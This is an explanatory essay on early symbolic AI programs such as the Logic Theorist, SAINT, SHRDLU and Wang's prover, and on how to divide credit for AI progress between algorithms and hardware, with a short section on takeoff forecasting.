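# Early symbolic AI and the split between algorithmic and hardware progress

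## What does it mean to credit AI progress to algorithms or to hardware?

In symbolic AI, a program manipulates explicit symbols, such as logical formulas or chess pieces, by rules that people have written. This was the main approach to artificial intelligence from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name, until well into the 1980s. A typical symbolic program treats a problem as a starting position, a set of permitted steps and a goal, and searches for a sequence of steps that reaches the goal. The number of sequences grows very quickly with their length, so researchers put much of their effort into heuristics, which are rules of thumb about which steps to try first. By the late 1970s such programs had proved theorems, solved calculus problems, played chess at club level and carried on typed conversations about a simulated table of toy blocks. They learned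 little or nothing from data, whereas most AI systems today are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on enormous numbers of examples.

Since the early days of symbolic AI, computers have become vastly faster and AI methods have changed almost beyond recognition. Researchers can quantify how much each change contributed to AI progress, but the results depend on what they count and how they define a contribution.

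### Units, and the size of the gap

Until the 1990s, engineers usually rated computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step, such as fetching a number from memory, comparing two numbers or jumping to another part of the program. Some instructions do far more work than others, so MIPS is a poor way to compare different kinds of computers, and by the mid-1980s engineers were mocking it as a measure of speed.

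Modern AI researchers measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP is an amount, so the unit to compare with MIPS, which is a rate, is FLOP per second. The conversion is inexact because many instructions are not FLOP. In 1959 Jack Gibson of IBM worked out a standard mix of instructions, mainly from seven scientific programs, and such operations made up about 12% of it. Counting every instruction as a FLOP therefore overstates an old machine's arithmetic speed roughly eightfold, which is small compared with the differences below.

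The IBM 7090, a large scientific computer first installed in December 1959, sold for $2.9 million. It did about 100,000 FLOP per second and had about 150 kilobytes of main memory. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out that this total includes the later stages of training as well as the first. The table shows how long single machines would take to do 10^26 operations. Where a machine has only a MIPS rating, one instruction is counted as one operation.

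| Machine | Year | Operations per second | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIVAC I | 1951 | 2,000 | 1.6 quadrillion years |
| IBM 7090 | 1959 | 100,000 | 32 trillion years |
| VAX-11/780 | 1977 | 1 million | 3.2 trillion years |
| AMD Threadripper 3990X (desktop processor) | 2020 | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 million years |

AI companies finish such a run in months because they use many thousands of specialised chips at once.

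### Training, inference and research

Compute is the amount of calculation a program uses. Training compute is used once, to build a model, and inference compute is used each time the model runs. Research compute is used for experiments that test ideas before a final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, while the other 90% went into experiments.

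A symbolic program of the 1960s used almost no training compute. Programmers wrote its knowledge by hand, sometimes over years, including which rule of algebra to apply or which chess moves to consider. When someone gave the program a problem, the computer ran a search, which was inference. Programmers also ran trial versions to see where they failed, but each trial was another short search.

The natural measure for a chess program is compute per move, while for a language model it is usually training compute. Anyone comparing the two eras has to choose between these measures, and no FLOP count includes the years programmers spent on their programs.

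### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress lets a program reach the same result with less compute, or a better result with the same compute. In the symbolic era, that might have meant proving a given theorem in one minute instead of ten, or proving a harder theorem within the hour that the computer centre allowed. Researchers tend to prefer measuring the saving in compute because it is a simple ratio (ten times less compute), whereas the difficulty of a theorem has no obvious unit.

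An essay from the research organisation Epoch AI explains the link between the two with a graph that has training compute on the horizontal axis and ability on the vertical axis. A given method traces a rising line. A better method shifts the line to the left, which means it needs less compute to reach the same ability and achieves greater ability with the same compute. The essay uses the term "software progress" because much of the shift may come from better training data rather than from algorithms in the strict sense.

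The size of the shift gives a definition of effective compute:

C = A × T

Here T is the compute spent, A is the efficiency of the methods relative to a base year, and C is the compute the base year's methods would have needed for the same result. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If this factor, measured on a small model, also holds for a large one, then A is 700 with 2019 as the base year, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would have an effective compute of 7 × 10^27 FLOP.

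That proviso is serious, and A also depends on how progress is measured. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported Anthropic's own data, in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 points on the company's internal index of capability tests. Someone measuring A would find almost no progress across the three models using loss but some using the index, though part of that gain may reflect extra compute spent in the later stages of training.

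An advance can also count as the first form of progress but not the second. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the ability of BERT, the larger model, with 3% of its training compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold in the first form of progress, but it may be no gain in the second, because a developer at the frontier has no larger model to copy from. The usual accounting also leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so it counts earlier spending on hardware as an improvement in algorithms.

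### Dividing a product into shares

Suppose that over some period compute grew 10^7-fold and efficiency 10^4-fold. Effective compute then grew 10^11-fold. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log C = log A + log T, or 11 = 4 + 7

Compute gets 7/11 (64%) of the credit, and algorithms get 4/11 (36%). The calculation gives every tenfold increase equal weight, whichever factor it comes from and whenever it happens. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies a statistical version of the same idea to recent models and finds that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about six each year.

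"Hardware" is a loose label for the larger share, because T rises not only when chips get faster but also when a company buys more of them or runs them for longer. Money has mattered a good deal in recent years. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Anthropic and OpenAI have used revenue and investment to expand their compute faster than the world's total has grown.

The 64% is also a share of effective compute, but a reader may want a share of ability. The two shares are equal if every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the test being used. Often it doesn't, and then each share of ability depends on whether the algorithmic or the hardware gains are counted first.

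### The same gain, credited twice

Take an invented test on which an old and a new program each run on an old and a new machine.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Old program** | 10 points | 30 points |
| **New program** | 20 points | 100 points |

The total gain is 90 points. If the machine changes first, the old program's score rises from 10 to 30, so hardware accounts for 20 points and algorithms for the other 70. If the program changes first, the score rises from 10 to 20, so algorithms account for 10 points and hardware for 80. Hardware's share is therefore 22% or 89% depending on the order, even though every number in the table is certain. Separately, the two changes add only 30 points. The other 60 appear only when both are present, so they count toward whichever change comes last.

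Taking logarithms narrows the disagreement but does not remove it. The new machine multiplies the old program's score by 3 and the new program's score by 5, so hardware's log-share is 48% or 70%, depending on which program is used to measure it. If the new program had scored 60 on the new machine, the multiplier would have been 3 in both rows, and hardware's share would have been 61% in either order. The formula C = A × T assumes this second case, because it applies the same A at every level of T. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many modern methods violate this assumption because they help more at larger scales.

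So "contribution" has at least three readings, and they suit different questions.

- **Hardware first** (20 points to hardware, 70 to algorithms) tells us what faster machines would have achieved if everyone had kept the old program.
- **Algorithms first** (10 to algorithms, 80 to hardware) tells us what the new program could have done on the old machine. A historian who wonders whether the computers of the 1970s were already good enough needs this one.
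- **An average of the two orders** gives hardware 50 points and algorithms 40. Game theorists call it the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among those who produced it. It is a reasonable way to share out credit when neither order has a better claim, but it does not describe what would have happened without one of the inputs.

All of these assume that the program and the machine can be swapped independently. That is nearly true of old chess programs, but in modern AI research each input helps to produce the other. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which investment in compute also leads to better algorithms. If the model is right, a halt in compute growth would slow algorithmic progress too, and the 36% in the earlier example would overstate what algorithms could have done alone.

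Progress credited to hardware can also depend on better software. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that keeping ever faster chips busy takes a great deal of engineering. If a company moves to bigger and faster clusters and still uses the same percentage of its chips' peak speed as last year, it appears from outside to have bought a lot of compute and made no algorithmic progress. But its engineers had to improve the software to make some of that compute usable.

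The way credit is divided can change the result substantially, as a dispute from November 2026 shows. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that AI itself accounted for 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more research compute, since otherwise their ideas go untested. Crediting that compute separately lowers AI's share to below 50%. One formula Tadepalli uses makes software progress proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, so if both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the logarithmic gain and compute for 45%. One could answer that if AI was the reason for buying the compute, AI deserves credit for the purchase too. More data would not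 settle this, because one side compares what happened with a world where the company lacks the AI but still buys the extra compute, and the other with a world where it has neither.

### Why forecasters care about the split

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasters usually call a takeoff fast if it lasts weeks or months, and slow if it lasts many years.

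A hardware overhang occurs when existing computers could do much more with better algorithms that nobody has found yet. When someone finds them, AI ability can jump without new hardware.

The split between algorithms and hardware matters because the two improve on different schedules. A new algorithm is text, so its inventors can copy it to all their computers and may be using it, or training a model with it, within weeks. Hardware takes years to expand because new chips need factories and new data centres need land, buildings and electricity. A single company can expand faster for a while by taking a larger share of existing compute. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably still use less than half of the world's AI compute, but expects that their share may become much larger within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on how quickly the world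 produces chips.

If better methods on existing machines can produce most of the progress, a fast takeoff is easier to imagine, especially once AI systems do the research themselves. Whether that process would sustain itself depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A historical log-share is weak evidence of how much better methods can achieve on existing machines, since it describes a period when both inputs were growing. The forecaster's question is closer to the algorithms-first reading, with today's computers in place of the old machine. In the invented table, someone who has only the old machine and discovers the new program gains 10 points immediately and the other 80 only when the new machine arrives.

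## What did the symbolic programs of 1956–1976 do, and on what machines?

People remember the first two decades of AI mainly for ten programs. Most of them ran on computers that did fewer than half a million additions a second.

At first, memory was as tight a limit as speed. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that serious AI began as soon as computers had about 4,000 words of random-access memory, a word being the chunk of data a machine handles at once. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, usually counted as the first AI program, for JOHNNIAC, a computer that the RAND Corporation had built for its own use in Santa Monica. According to *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems*, RAND shut JOHNNIAC down from August 1954 to February 1955 to replace its 256-word memory with one of 4,096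 words. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, recounts that at the end of 1955, before the program was ready for the machine, students acted it out by hand with cards that stood for the data. The program ran on JOHNNIAC in 1956.

In the table, speed means simple additions per second, a rough guide to instructions per second. A dash means no figure is given.

| Program and year | Task | Result | Machine | Speed | Memory | Time per problem |
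|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist, 1956 | Theorems in logic | 38 of 52 proved | JOHNNIAC | 33,000 | 4,096 words (20 KB), plus a drum | 12 minutes for one of the harder proofs |
| Samuel's checkers player, 1959 | Checkers (draughts) | Outplayed its author after 8 to 10 hours of practice | IBM 704 | 40,000 | – | – |
| SAINT, 1961 | Symbolic integration | 52 of 54 exam problems | IBM 7090 | 230,000 | 32,768 words (150 KB) | 2 minutes on average |
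| ANALOGY, 1963 | Geometric analogies | Selected test items | IBM 7090 | 230,000 | 32,768 words (150 KB) | – |
| STUDENT, 1964 | Algebra word problems | Worked examples | IBM 7094 | 250,000 | 32,768 words (150 KB) | – |
| ELIZA, 1966 | Typed conversation | Demonstration only | IBM 7094 | 250,000 | – | – |
| Mac Hack VI, 1967 | Chess | Tournament rating of roughly 1,400 | PDP-6 | about 250,000 | – | Tournament time limits |
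| DENDRAL, from 1965 | Molecular structure from mass spectra | Selected families of compounds | Several | – | – | – |
| SHRDLU, 1970 | English dialogue about toy blocks | Demonstration only | PDP-10 | about 350,000 | 80,000 words (360 KB) | 5 to 20 seconds per sentence |
| Shakey, 1966–72 | Robot planning and navigation | Demonstration only | SDS 940, then PDP-10 | – | – | – |

Only four of the ten rows have a result that one could call a score, and each of those is on a different scale.

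### Working backwards from a theorem

The Logic Theorist worked on propositional logic, which deals with how "and", "or", "not" and "implies" combine whole statements. Starting from the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic, it searched for proofs of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter.

One way to prove a theorem is to start from the axioms and derive consequences until the theorem turns up. Nearly all the consequences are irrelevant, so this can take practically for ever. The Logic Theorist began with the theorem instead and looked for something that would be enough to establish it. It had three main methods:

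1. Substitution: look for an axiom or earlier theorem that turns into the target when its variables are replaced.
2. Detachment: to prove B, find a known statement of the form "A implies B", then try to prove A.
3. Chaining: to prove "A implies C", find a known "A implies B", then try to prove "B implies C". The program could also chain from the other end.

Detachment and chaining replace one problem with another, which the program adds to a list of subproblems. It works through the list until substitution solves one of them.

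Take theorem 2.45, which in words is: if "p or q" is false, then p is false. Substitution fails. Detachment then finds an earlier theorem:

(A implies B) implies (not-B implies not-A)

Its right-hand side matches the target if A is p and B is "p or q". The left-hand side, "p implies (p or q)", then becomes the new subproblem. This follows from another earlier theorem by direct substitution, so the search ends, and the steps in reverse order form the proof.

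Written out, the proof has five lines, and JOHNNIAC took 12 minutes to find it. Nearly all that time went into other known statements that also seemed to fit and led nowhere. We can estimate the number of instructions from the machine's published timings. The survey from the mid-1950s lists 15 microseconds for an addition and another 15 to reach the core memory, or 30 in all:

720 seconds ÷ 0.00003 seconds ≈ 24 million instructions

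RAND later replaced the adder, which cut the total to 25 microseconds, according to BRL's *JOHNNIAC* (1961), an entry in a survey by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories. At that speed, JOHNNIAC could execute 29 million instructions in 12 minutes. Both this figure and the earlier 24 million are probably too high, because multiplication took far longer than addition. They also overstate how much reasoning the program did, since it was written in a special list-handling language and JOHNNIAC spent many instructions interpreting each step. The modern desktop processor that does 2.4 trillion operations a second would get through 24 million in about 10 microseconds.

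The program proved 38 of the 52 theorems. It spent 23 minutes failing to prove theorem 2.31, which lets one regroup a chain of "or"s. Most of its 14 failures came when it ran out of time or memory, though its developers knew that its methods could never prove one theorem and suspected the same of another. So JOHNNIAC's limits explain some of the failures, but the search was also wasteful, as the logician Hao Wang soon showed with a much faster program for the same kind of theorem.

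### Integrals and games

James Slagle's SAINT (Symbolic Automatic Integrator) solved integrals from first-year calculus. Integration suits a search program because students have no simple recipe that works every time. They learn a few dozen standard results and a set of tricks, and they try tricks until the problem turns into something they recognise.

SAINT worked in much the same way. Slagle gave it 26 standard forms that it could integrate immediately, and 18 transformations. Eight of these were safe steps, such as moving a constant outside the integral or splitting a sum into its terms, and SAINT took them whenever they applied. The other ten were heuristic steps, which could help or make things worse.

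SAINT kept its goals in a tree. Splitting a sum created goals that all had to succeed, since the answer needed every term. Trying different substitutions created alternative goals, only one of which had to succeed. When several goals were waiting, SAINT estimated how hard each one was, mainly from how deeply its functions were nested, and tried the easiest first.

One of Slagle's examples was the integral of x⁴/(1 − x²)^(5/2). It goes like this:

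1. No standard form fits. A heuristic transformation suggests the substitution x = sin y, which gives the integral of sin⁴y/cos⁴y.
2. This can be rewritten in several ways, each of which becomes an alternative goal. The simplest-looking is the integral of tan⁴y.
3. The substitution z = tan y turns that into the integral of z⁴/(1 + z²).
4. Division gives z² − 1 + 1/(1 + z²). Each of the three terms now has to be integrated, and each is easy.
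5. With all three done, the program drops the unused alternatives and substitutes back to get an answer in x.

Slagle tested SAINT on 54 problems from final examinations in freshman calculus at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It solved 52, in two minutes each on average. An addition on the IBM 7090 took about 4.4 microseconds, so:

120 seconds ÷ 0.0000044 seconds ≈ 27 million instructions

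That is close to the figure for the Logic Theorist's 12-minute proof, though SAINT ran on a machine seven times as fast. I wouldn't read much into the match, because we have no common measure of difficulty for the two tasks. Slagle thought SAINT would have benefited greatly from more memory and better tools for manipulating symbols. He put it at about the level of a good freshman, which is a fair description of its exam results but not evidence that it could have learned the material in the next course.

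Games were a better test, because opponents don't choose their moves to suit the programmer. They also show why these programs needed heuristics. According to a Computer History Museum essay, a chess position has up to 38 legal moves, and most early programs could look only four moves ahead. Four moves with 38 choices each make about 2.1 million sequences. If examining each sequence took 1,000 instructions, a machine running 250,000 instructions a second would need more than two hours per move. Alpha-beta pruning let a program safely skip some sequences that could not change its decision, but it still had to be selective about which of the others it examined.

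Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT and an experienced chess player, used chess knowledge to limit the moves his program Mac Hack VI considered. It searched only the most plausible ones, about 15 at the first two levels of the search and fewer further down. In 1967 it became the first program to play in human tournaments, where it earned a rating of roughly 1,400 on the Elo scale, which uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict how they will score against each other. An ordinary club player has a similar rating. The program also beat Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and prominent critic of AI. Researchers enjoyed the win, but Dreyfus was not a particularly good player, so the tournament results are much better evidence of the program's strength.

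Unlike the other nine programs, Arthur Samuel's checkers program, written at IBM, learned a good deal from its own play. It scored a position by adding up weighted features, such as how many pieces each side had and how freely they could move. If looking ahead gave a different score from the immediate one, the program adjusted the weights. After 8 to 10 hours of play it was better at checkers than Samuel, though how impressive that is depends on how good he was. In 1966 a later version lost all eight of its games against two contenders for the world championship, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury.

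### Programs that took English

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, written at MIT, is still the best-known conversational program of the period, though it did the least. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist who turns the patient's remarks back into questions. Winograd (1971) explains in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* that ELIZA rearranged the words of the input by simple patterns and had stock phrases for a few keywords. A sentence containing "mother" might prompt a request to hear more about the family. The replies were often silly because the program had no information about what the words meant.

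Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, also from MIT, solved algebra problems written in a restricted form of English by turning them into equations. In one problem, the number of customers Tom gets is twice the square of 20% of the number of advertisements he runs, and he runs 45 advertisements. STUDENT treated "the number of customers Tom gets" as the name of an unknown and "twice" and "square" as operations, and it calculated the answer as 162. It needed no information about what a customer is. Bobrow himself gave an example of this approach's weakness. In "the number of times I went to the movies", STUDENT interpreted "times" as multiplication.

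Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT to show that a program could do better with detailed knowledge of its subject. SHRDLU's subject was a simulated table with a box and some coloured blocks and pyramids, which a simulated robot arm could move. A person typed commands and questions, and a display showed the result.

SHRDLU's main parts were a parser, which worked out the grammar of a sentence, a set of meaning rules, and a planner that could draw conclusions about the blocks and decide how to move them. Earlier systems usually finished parsing before they considered the meaning. In SHRDLU each part could call on the others halfway through a sentence. Suppose someone types "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box":

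1. The program looks up each word and strips off any endings, so that the dictionary needs only root forms.
2. The parser begins to group the words. "The blue pyramid on the block" could be a single phrase, naming a pyramid that is already on a block. Or the phrase could end at "pyramid", in which case "on the block in the box" is where the pyramid should go.
3. As each phrase takes shape, the meaning rules turn it into a description, and the planner checks it against the current scene. In Winograd's example no blue pyramid is sitting on a block, so the first reading fails and the parser carries on with the second.
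4. The command becomes a goal. The planner has a small program for each kind of goal, which sets up further goals as needed. To pick up a covered block, for instance, it must first find a space for whatever is on top.
5. The program carries out the moves, updates its model of the scene and keeps a record of what it did and for what purpose.

SHRDLU used the record in step 5 to answer questions about its actions. When Winograd asked why it had moved an object, it gave the goal that the move served. When he kept asking why, it traced the goals back to the original command and printed "because you asked me to".

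Winograd reports that each sentence took 5 to 20 seconds. He gives no speed for the PDP-10, but an early model did roughly 350,000 simple instructions a second:

5 × 350,000 ≈ 1.8 million instructions, and 20 × 350,000 = 7 million

The true number may be lower, since several people shared the machine and the time may include waiting. Even this estimate is well below the roughly 24 million that the Logic Theorist needed for a five-line proof, probably because SHRDLU had much less to search. The Logic Theorist had few facts and tried a great many combinations of them, while SHRDLU's rules usually specified what to do next.

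### Diagrams, molecules and a robot

Thomas Evans's ANALOGY was written to answer a standard type of intelligence-test question, "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five?" It looked for a rule that turned A into B, such as "remove the inner shape", and chose the answer that needed the least change to that rule. A person first had to describe each drawing to it as a list of points, lines and curves. People find such puzzles easy largely because they readily see the shapes. ANALOGY worked out some of this from the lines, but it never had to interpret an actual picture.

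The Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot, to find its way between rooms and push boxes. It had a radio link to a computer and had to interpret images from a camera. Its planner worked out a sequence of actions before the robot moved. The researchers made its surroundings as easy as they could, with plain walls and large, simple boxes. Even so, the robot's movements could differ from the plan, a problem SHRDLU's simulated arm never had. The team devised the A* search method to plan Shakey's routes, and it is still common in satellite navigation.

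DENDRAL came closest to doing real work. A mass spectrometer breaks up molecules and records the masses of the fragments as a spectrum, from which chemists try to infer the original structure. Edward Feigenbaum, Bruce Buchanan, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and others at Stanford University wrote DENDRAL to help with this task. The program listed the structures consistent with a compound's formula and used chemists' rules to discard most of them. It then predicted the spectrum of each remaining structure and compared it with the real one. Skinner calls DENDRAL AI's first significant success in a difficult scientific domain. I think that is right, although the domain was narrow, and a specialist had to supply new rules for each new family of compounds.

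### How far the results reached

A success rate means little without knowing where the problems came from. The Logic Theorist tried 52 theorems in the order of Whitehead and Russell's book, which they had arranged so that each theorem would follow from earlier ones. This made the theorems easier to prove than they would have been in random order. SAINT's exam questions were a fairer test, since teachers had written them for students and not for a program. Still, Slagle knew the syllabus when he chose SAINT's transformations.

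Winograd illustrated SHRDLU with a remarkable dialogue of more than forty exchanges, which he picked to display particular abilities. His standard for the grammar was that someone with no knowledge of the system should be able to type any reasonable sentence within its vocabulary and have it understood. We can't tell from the dialogue how often the program met that standard, because the exchanges aren't a sample of what strangers would have typed.

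Winograd's program had a vocabulary of about 200 words. When he typed "steeple", it stopped and reported that the word was unknown. He defined a steeple as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program then built one. It could learn a new word if he could define it in terms it already had. It had gaps even within the world of blocks. When asked whether a pyramid could support another pyramid, it replied that it didn't know, because it found no example on the table. When told to stack two pyramids, it tried and failed.

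Researchers at the time knew that these worlds were small, but they hoped that a method that worked in one would also work in a larger world once somebody had added the facts. The essay *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* argues that this hope was not foolish. People who understood SHRDLU knew how simple it was, so its success suggested to them that understanding language might be simple too. That account of their thinking seems plausible to me. The weak point in the inference is that a small world removes the cases that make language hard: words with many senses, missing information, and references to things the program has no information about.

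Winograd himself came to a similar view. By the mid-1970s he thought that dialogue systems of this kind took too narrow a view of language, because they handled it one sentence and one fact at a time. He began a series of books on a new framework for language but published only the first volume. In a later remark, quoted by a reader in the discussion below the SHRDLU essay, he said that successful communication "depends on the real intelligence on the part of the listener". Since computers lacked that intelligence, he thought there were often better ways to communicate with them than in English. He doubted that more work of the same kind would ever produce such a listener, though he was not saying that SHRDLU had failed at its own task.

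The field as a whole moved in a similar direction. According to Newell, its attention shifted from search to knowledge between 1965 and 1980, and from toy tasks to real ones starting in 1975.

### Knowledge written by hand

Slagle chose SAINT's transformations, chemists supplied DENDRAL's rules, and Greenblatt wrote his understanding of chess into his program. Even Samuel, whose program set its own weights, had to think of the features it weighted.

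SHRDLU is the one case where we can see roughly how much of a program such hand-written knowledge took up, because Winograd broke down its use of memory:

| Contents | Thousands of words |
|---|---|
| General-purpose software (LISP, the parser's and planner's languages) | 25.1 |
| Knowledge of English | 22.5 |
| Knowledge of blocks, including the dictionary | 16.5 |
| The current scene | 2.5 |

The two rows of knowledge total 39,000 of the 66,600 words, or 59%. The program needed about another 12,000 words of free space to hold a conversation. Winograd wrote most of this over about two years, and memory is only a crude measure of that effort. He built on other people's work, including the programming language LISP and Carl Hewitt's design for the planner.

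So these programs had at least three inputs: the machine, the method and the labour of whoever wrote down the knowledge. A comparison of old and new programs on old and new machines counts the third as part of the program. If a program from 1975 does better than one from 1965 on the same computer, the cause may be a better search method or ten more years of people adding rules. Both count as algorithmic progress under the usual definition, but a better search method may help with many problems at once, while a rule about how pyramids stack helps only with problems that involve pyramids.

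The benefit of a faster computer also depends on the program. A chess program plays better on a faster computer, even without new ideas, because it can look further ahead. A computer a thousand times as fast would let SHRDLU answer in a few hundredths of a second or less, but would not expand its 200-word vocabulary.

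## How much did better methods gain while the machines stayed small?

In a few cases from this period, researchers tackled nearly the same task with different methods on computers of similar speed. In the clearest case, the logician Hao Wang wrote a program for the IBM 704 to prove the same 52 theorems used to test the Logic Theorist. He wrote it in the summer of 1958 at IBM's laboratory in Poughkeepsie, and reported in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) that it proved all of them.

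| | Logic Theorist on JOHNNIAC | Wang's program on the IBM 704 |
|---|---|---|
| The 52 theorems | 38 proved | 52 proved in under 5 minutes |
| Theorem 2.45 | 12 minutes | About 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | No proof after 23 minutes | About 6 seconds |
| All 220 or so propositional theorems in the first five chapters | – | 37 minutes |

Wang's times include reading punched cards and printing proofs, which took up about twelve-thirteenths of the total. The calculation for theorem 2.45 took less than a quarter of a second. At 40,000 additions a second, that is at most 10,000 instructions, against roughly 24 million for the Logic Theorist:

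24,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 2,400

The IBM 704 was only about 1.2 times as fast as JOHNNIAC, so nearly all the difference came from the program. Even if the Logic Theorist's list language wasted nine instructions in ten, Wang's method would still be 240 times as efficient on this theorem. No finite multiplier describes the gain on the theorem that the Logic Theorist's methods could never prove.

### A proof without wrong turns

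Wang's program worked on sequents. A sequent is two lists of statements with an arrow between them, and it means that if everything on the left is true, at least one thing on the right is true. The program had ten rules for removing words such as "not" and "or". Theorem 2.45 goes like this:

1. Start with: not-(p or q) → not-p
2. Remove the first "not" by moving its contents across the arrow: → not-p, (p or q)
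3. Do the same with the other "not": p → (p or q)
4. Replace "p or q" on the right with its two parts: p → p, q
5. The statement p is now on both sides, so the sequent must be true.

At each step the program took the leftmost logical word and applied the only rule that fitted it. The new sequent was true exactly when the old one was, so the program never had to backtrack. Every step removed a logical word, so the program always finished. The Logic Theorist's method of detachment had neither advantage, because the subproblem it created could be false or harder to prove than the original. The logicians Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen had shown in the 1930s that proofs in logic don't need steps like detachment.

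So the mathematics was about twenty years old when researchers began using JOHNNIAC to look for proofs. Wang's program would probably have fitted on JOHNNIAC too, which makes this a small example of a hardware overhang. The program had about 1,000 lines, and it proved each theorem from scratch, so it did not need to store earlier ones.

Proofs could still grow exponentially, because some rules split a sequent into two and the program had to prove both. A statement with k logical words could need up to 2^(k+1) − 1 lines. Wang tried one with 13 uses of "if and only if", which took about 16,000 lines and nearly 30 minutes without printing. This mattered little for the theorems in *Principia* because they were short.

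### Was it a fair contest?

Wang expected people to object that the two programs had different aims. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) presented their program as a theory of human problem solving. Psychologists could test it by comparing which problems it solved, and how long it took, with people's results. Their report *The Logic Theory Machine* contrasted the program's heuristics, which resembled those they had observed in people, with the systematic algorithms that computers ordinarily used. A program that never tries a step that fails is a poor model of a student struggling with a proof. Davis (2011), in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, also pointed out that Wang's program didn't try to produce proofs in Whitehead and Russell's style.

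This is a good defence of the Logic Theorist as psychology, but it doesn't make the program more efficient. Newell and his colleagues had also claimed that an automatic procedure they considered would have taken thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang replied that they had picked a particularly bad procedure. He likened their approach to taking a butcher's knife to a chicken and said they had "failed even to kill the chicken".

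A more serious objection is that Wang chose problems that suited his method. Propositional logic is decidable, meaning that a single procedure can determine, in a finite number of steps, whether any given statement is a theorem. Once statements include "all" and "some", no procedure can do this for every case. A proof may need several copies of the same formula, and if a search with three copies fails, no general method can determine whether a fourth would help.

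Another of Wang's programs took about an hour to prove about 85% of the more than 150 theorems with "all", "some" and "equals" in the next five chapters of *Principia*. He was surprised to find that every theorem in the book's treatment of "all" and "some" belonged to a simple decidable class. Logicians had underestimated how much they could settle mechanically, but this finding didn't help with problems outside the class.

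Fast proof methods also did not solve the problem of picking out interesting theorems. Wang's third program was meant to generate statements and keep the interesting theorems. It tested about 14,000 statements an hour and kept about 1,000, but its rules for spotting trivial results were so crude that he didn't try to analyse the output.

### Skipping moves in chess

Chess has no equivalent of Wang's rules. A program has to consider what each player might do, and the possibilities multiply with every ply (a move by one player). Alpha-beta pruning reduces this work, as a small example shows.

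Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The program scores each resulting position, and higher scores are better for White.

- After A, Black's replies lead to scores of 5 and 8. Black will choose 5, so A is worth 5.
- After B, Black's first reply leads to 3. Black can therefore hold White to 3 or less, and B is worse than A whatever the other reply leads to. The program skips it.

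How much the program can skip depends on the order in which it examines moves. If it had started with B, it would have had to score all four positions. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives an example with two moves at each turn and three plies, in which alpha-beta skips only one of the eight final positions, or leaves. If the best move had come first every time, it would have skipped three.

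The savings get much larger in deeper trees. To show that a move is bad, a program needs only one good reply to it, but to show that the reply is good it has to check every answer. So with perfect ordering, as *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* explains, the program searches all the moves at one level and only the first at the next. The number of leaves then multiplies by the full number of moves only about every second ply. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved that with b moves per position and d plies, the smallest possible number of leaves is

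b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets round d/2 up in the first term and down in the second. A chess position has about 35 moves on average:

| Plies | Leaves in a full search | Leaves in the best case | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 | 18 times |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 | 613 times |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 | 21,000 times |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million | 750,000 times |

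In the formula C = A × T, no single value of A fits alpha-beta, because its saving grows from a factor of 18 to a factor of 750,000 as the search gets deeper. Alpha-beta is a scale-dependent algorithm, and it helped much less on a machine that could search only two plies.

With the worst move ordering, alpha-beta search saves nothing, so programmers worked hard to guess which moves were good. They tried captures first, for instance, or moves that had just refuted another move. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) cites earlier research which found that four strong chess programs searched between 1.2 and 2.2 times the theoretical minimum. That left little to gain from better ordering alone.

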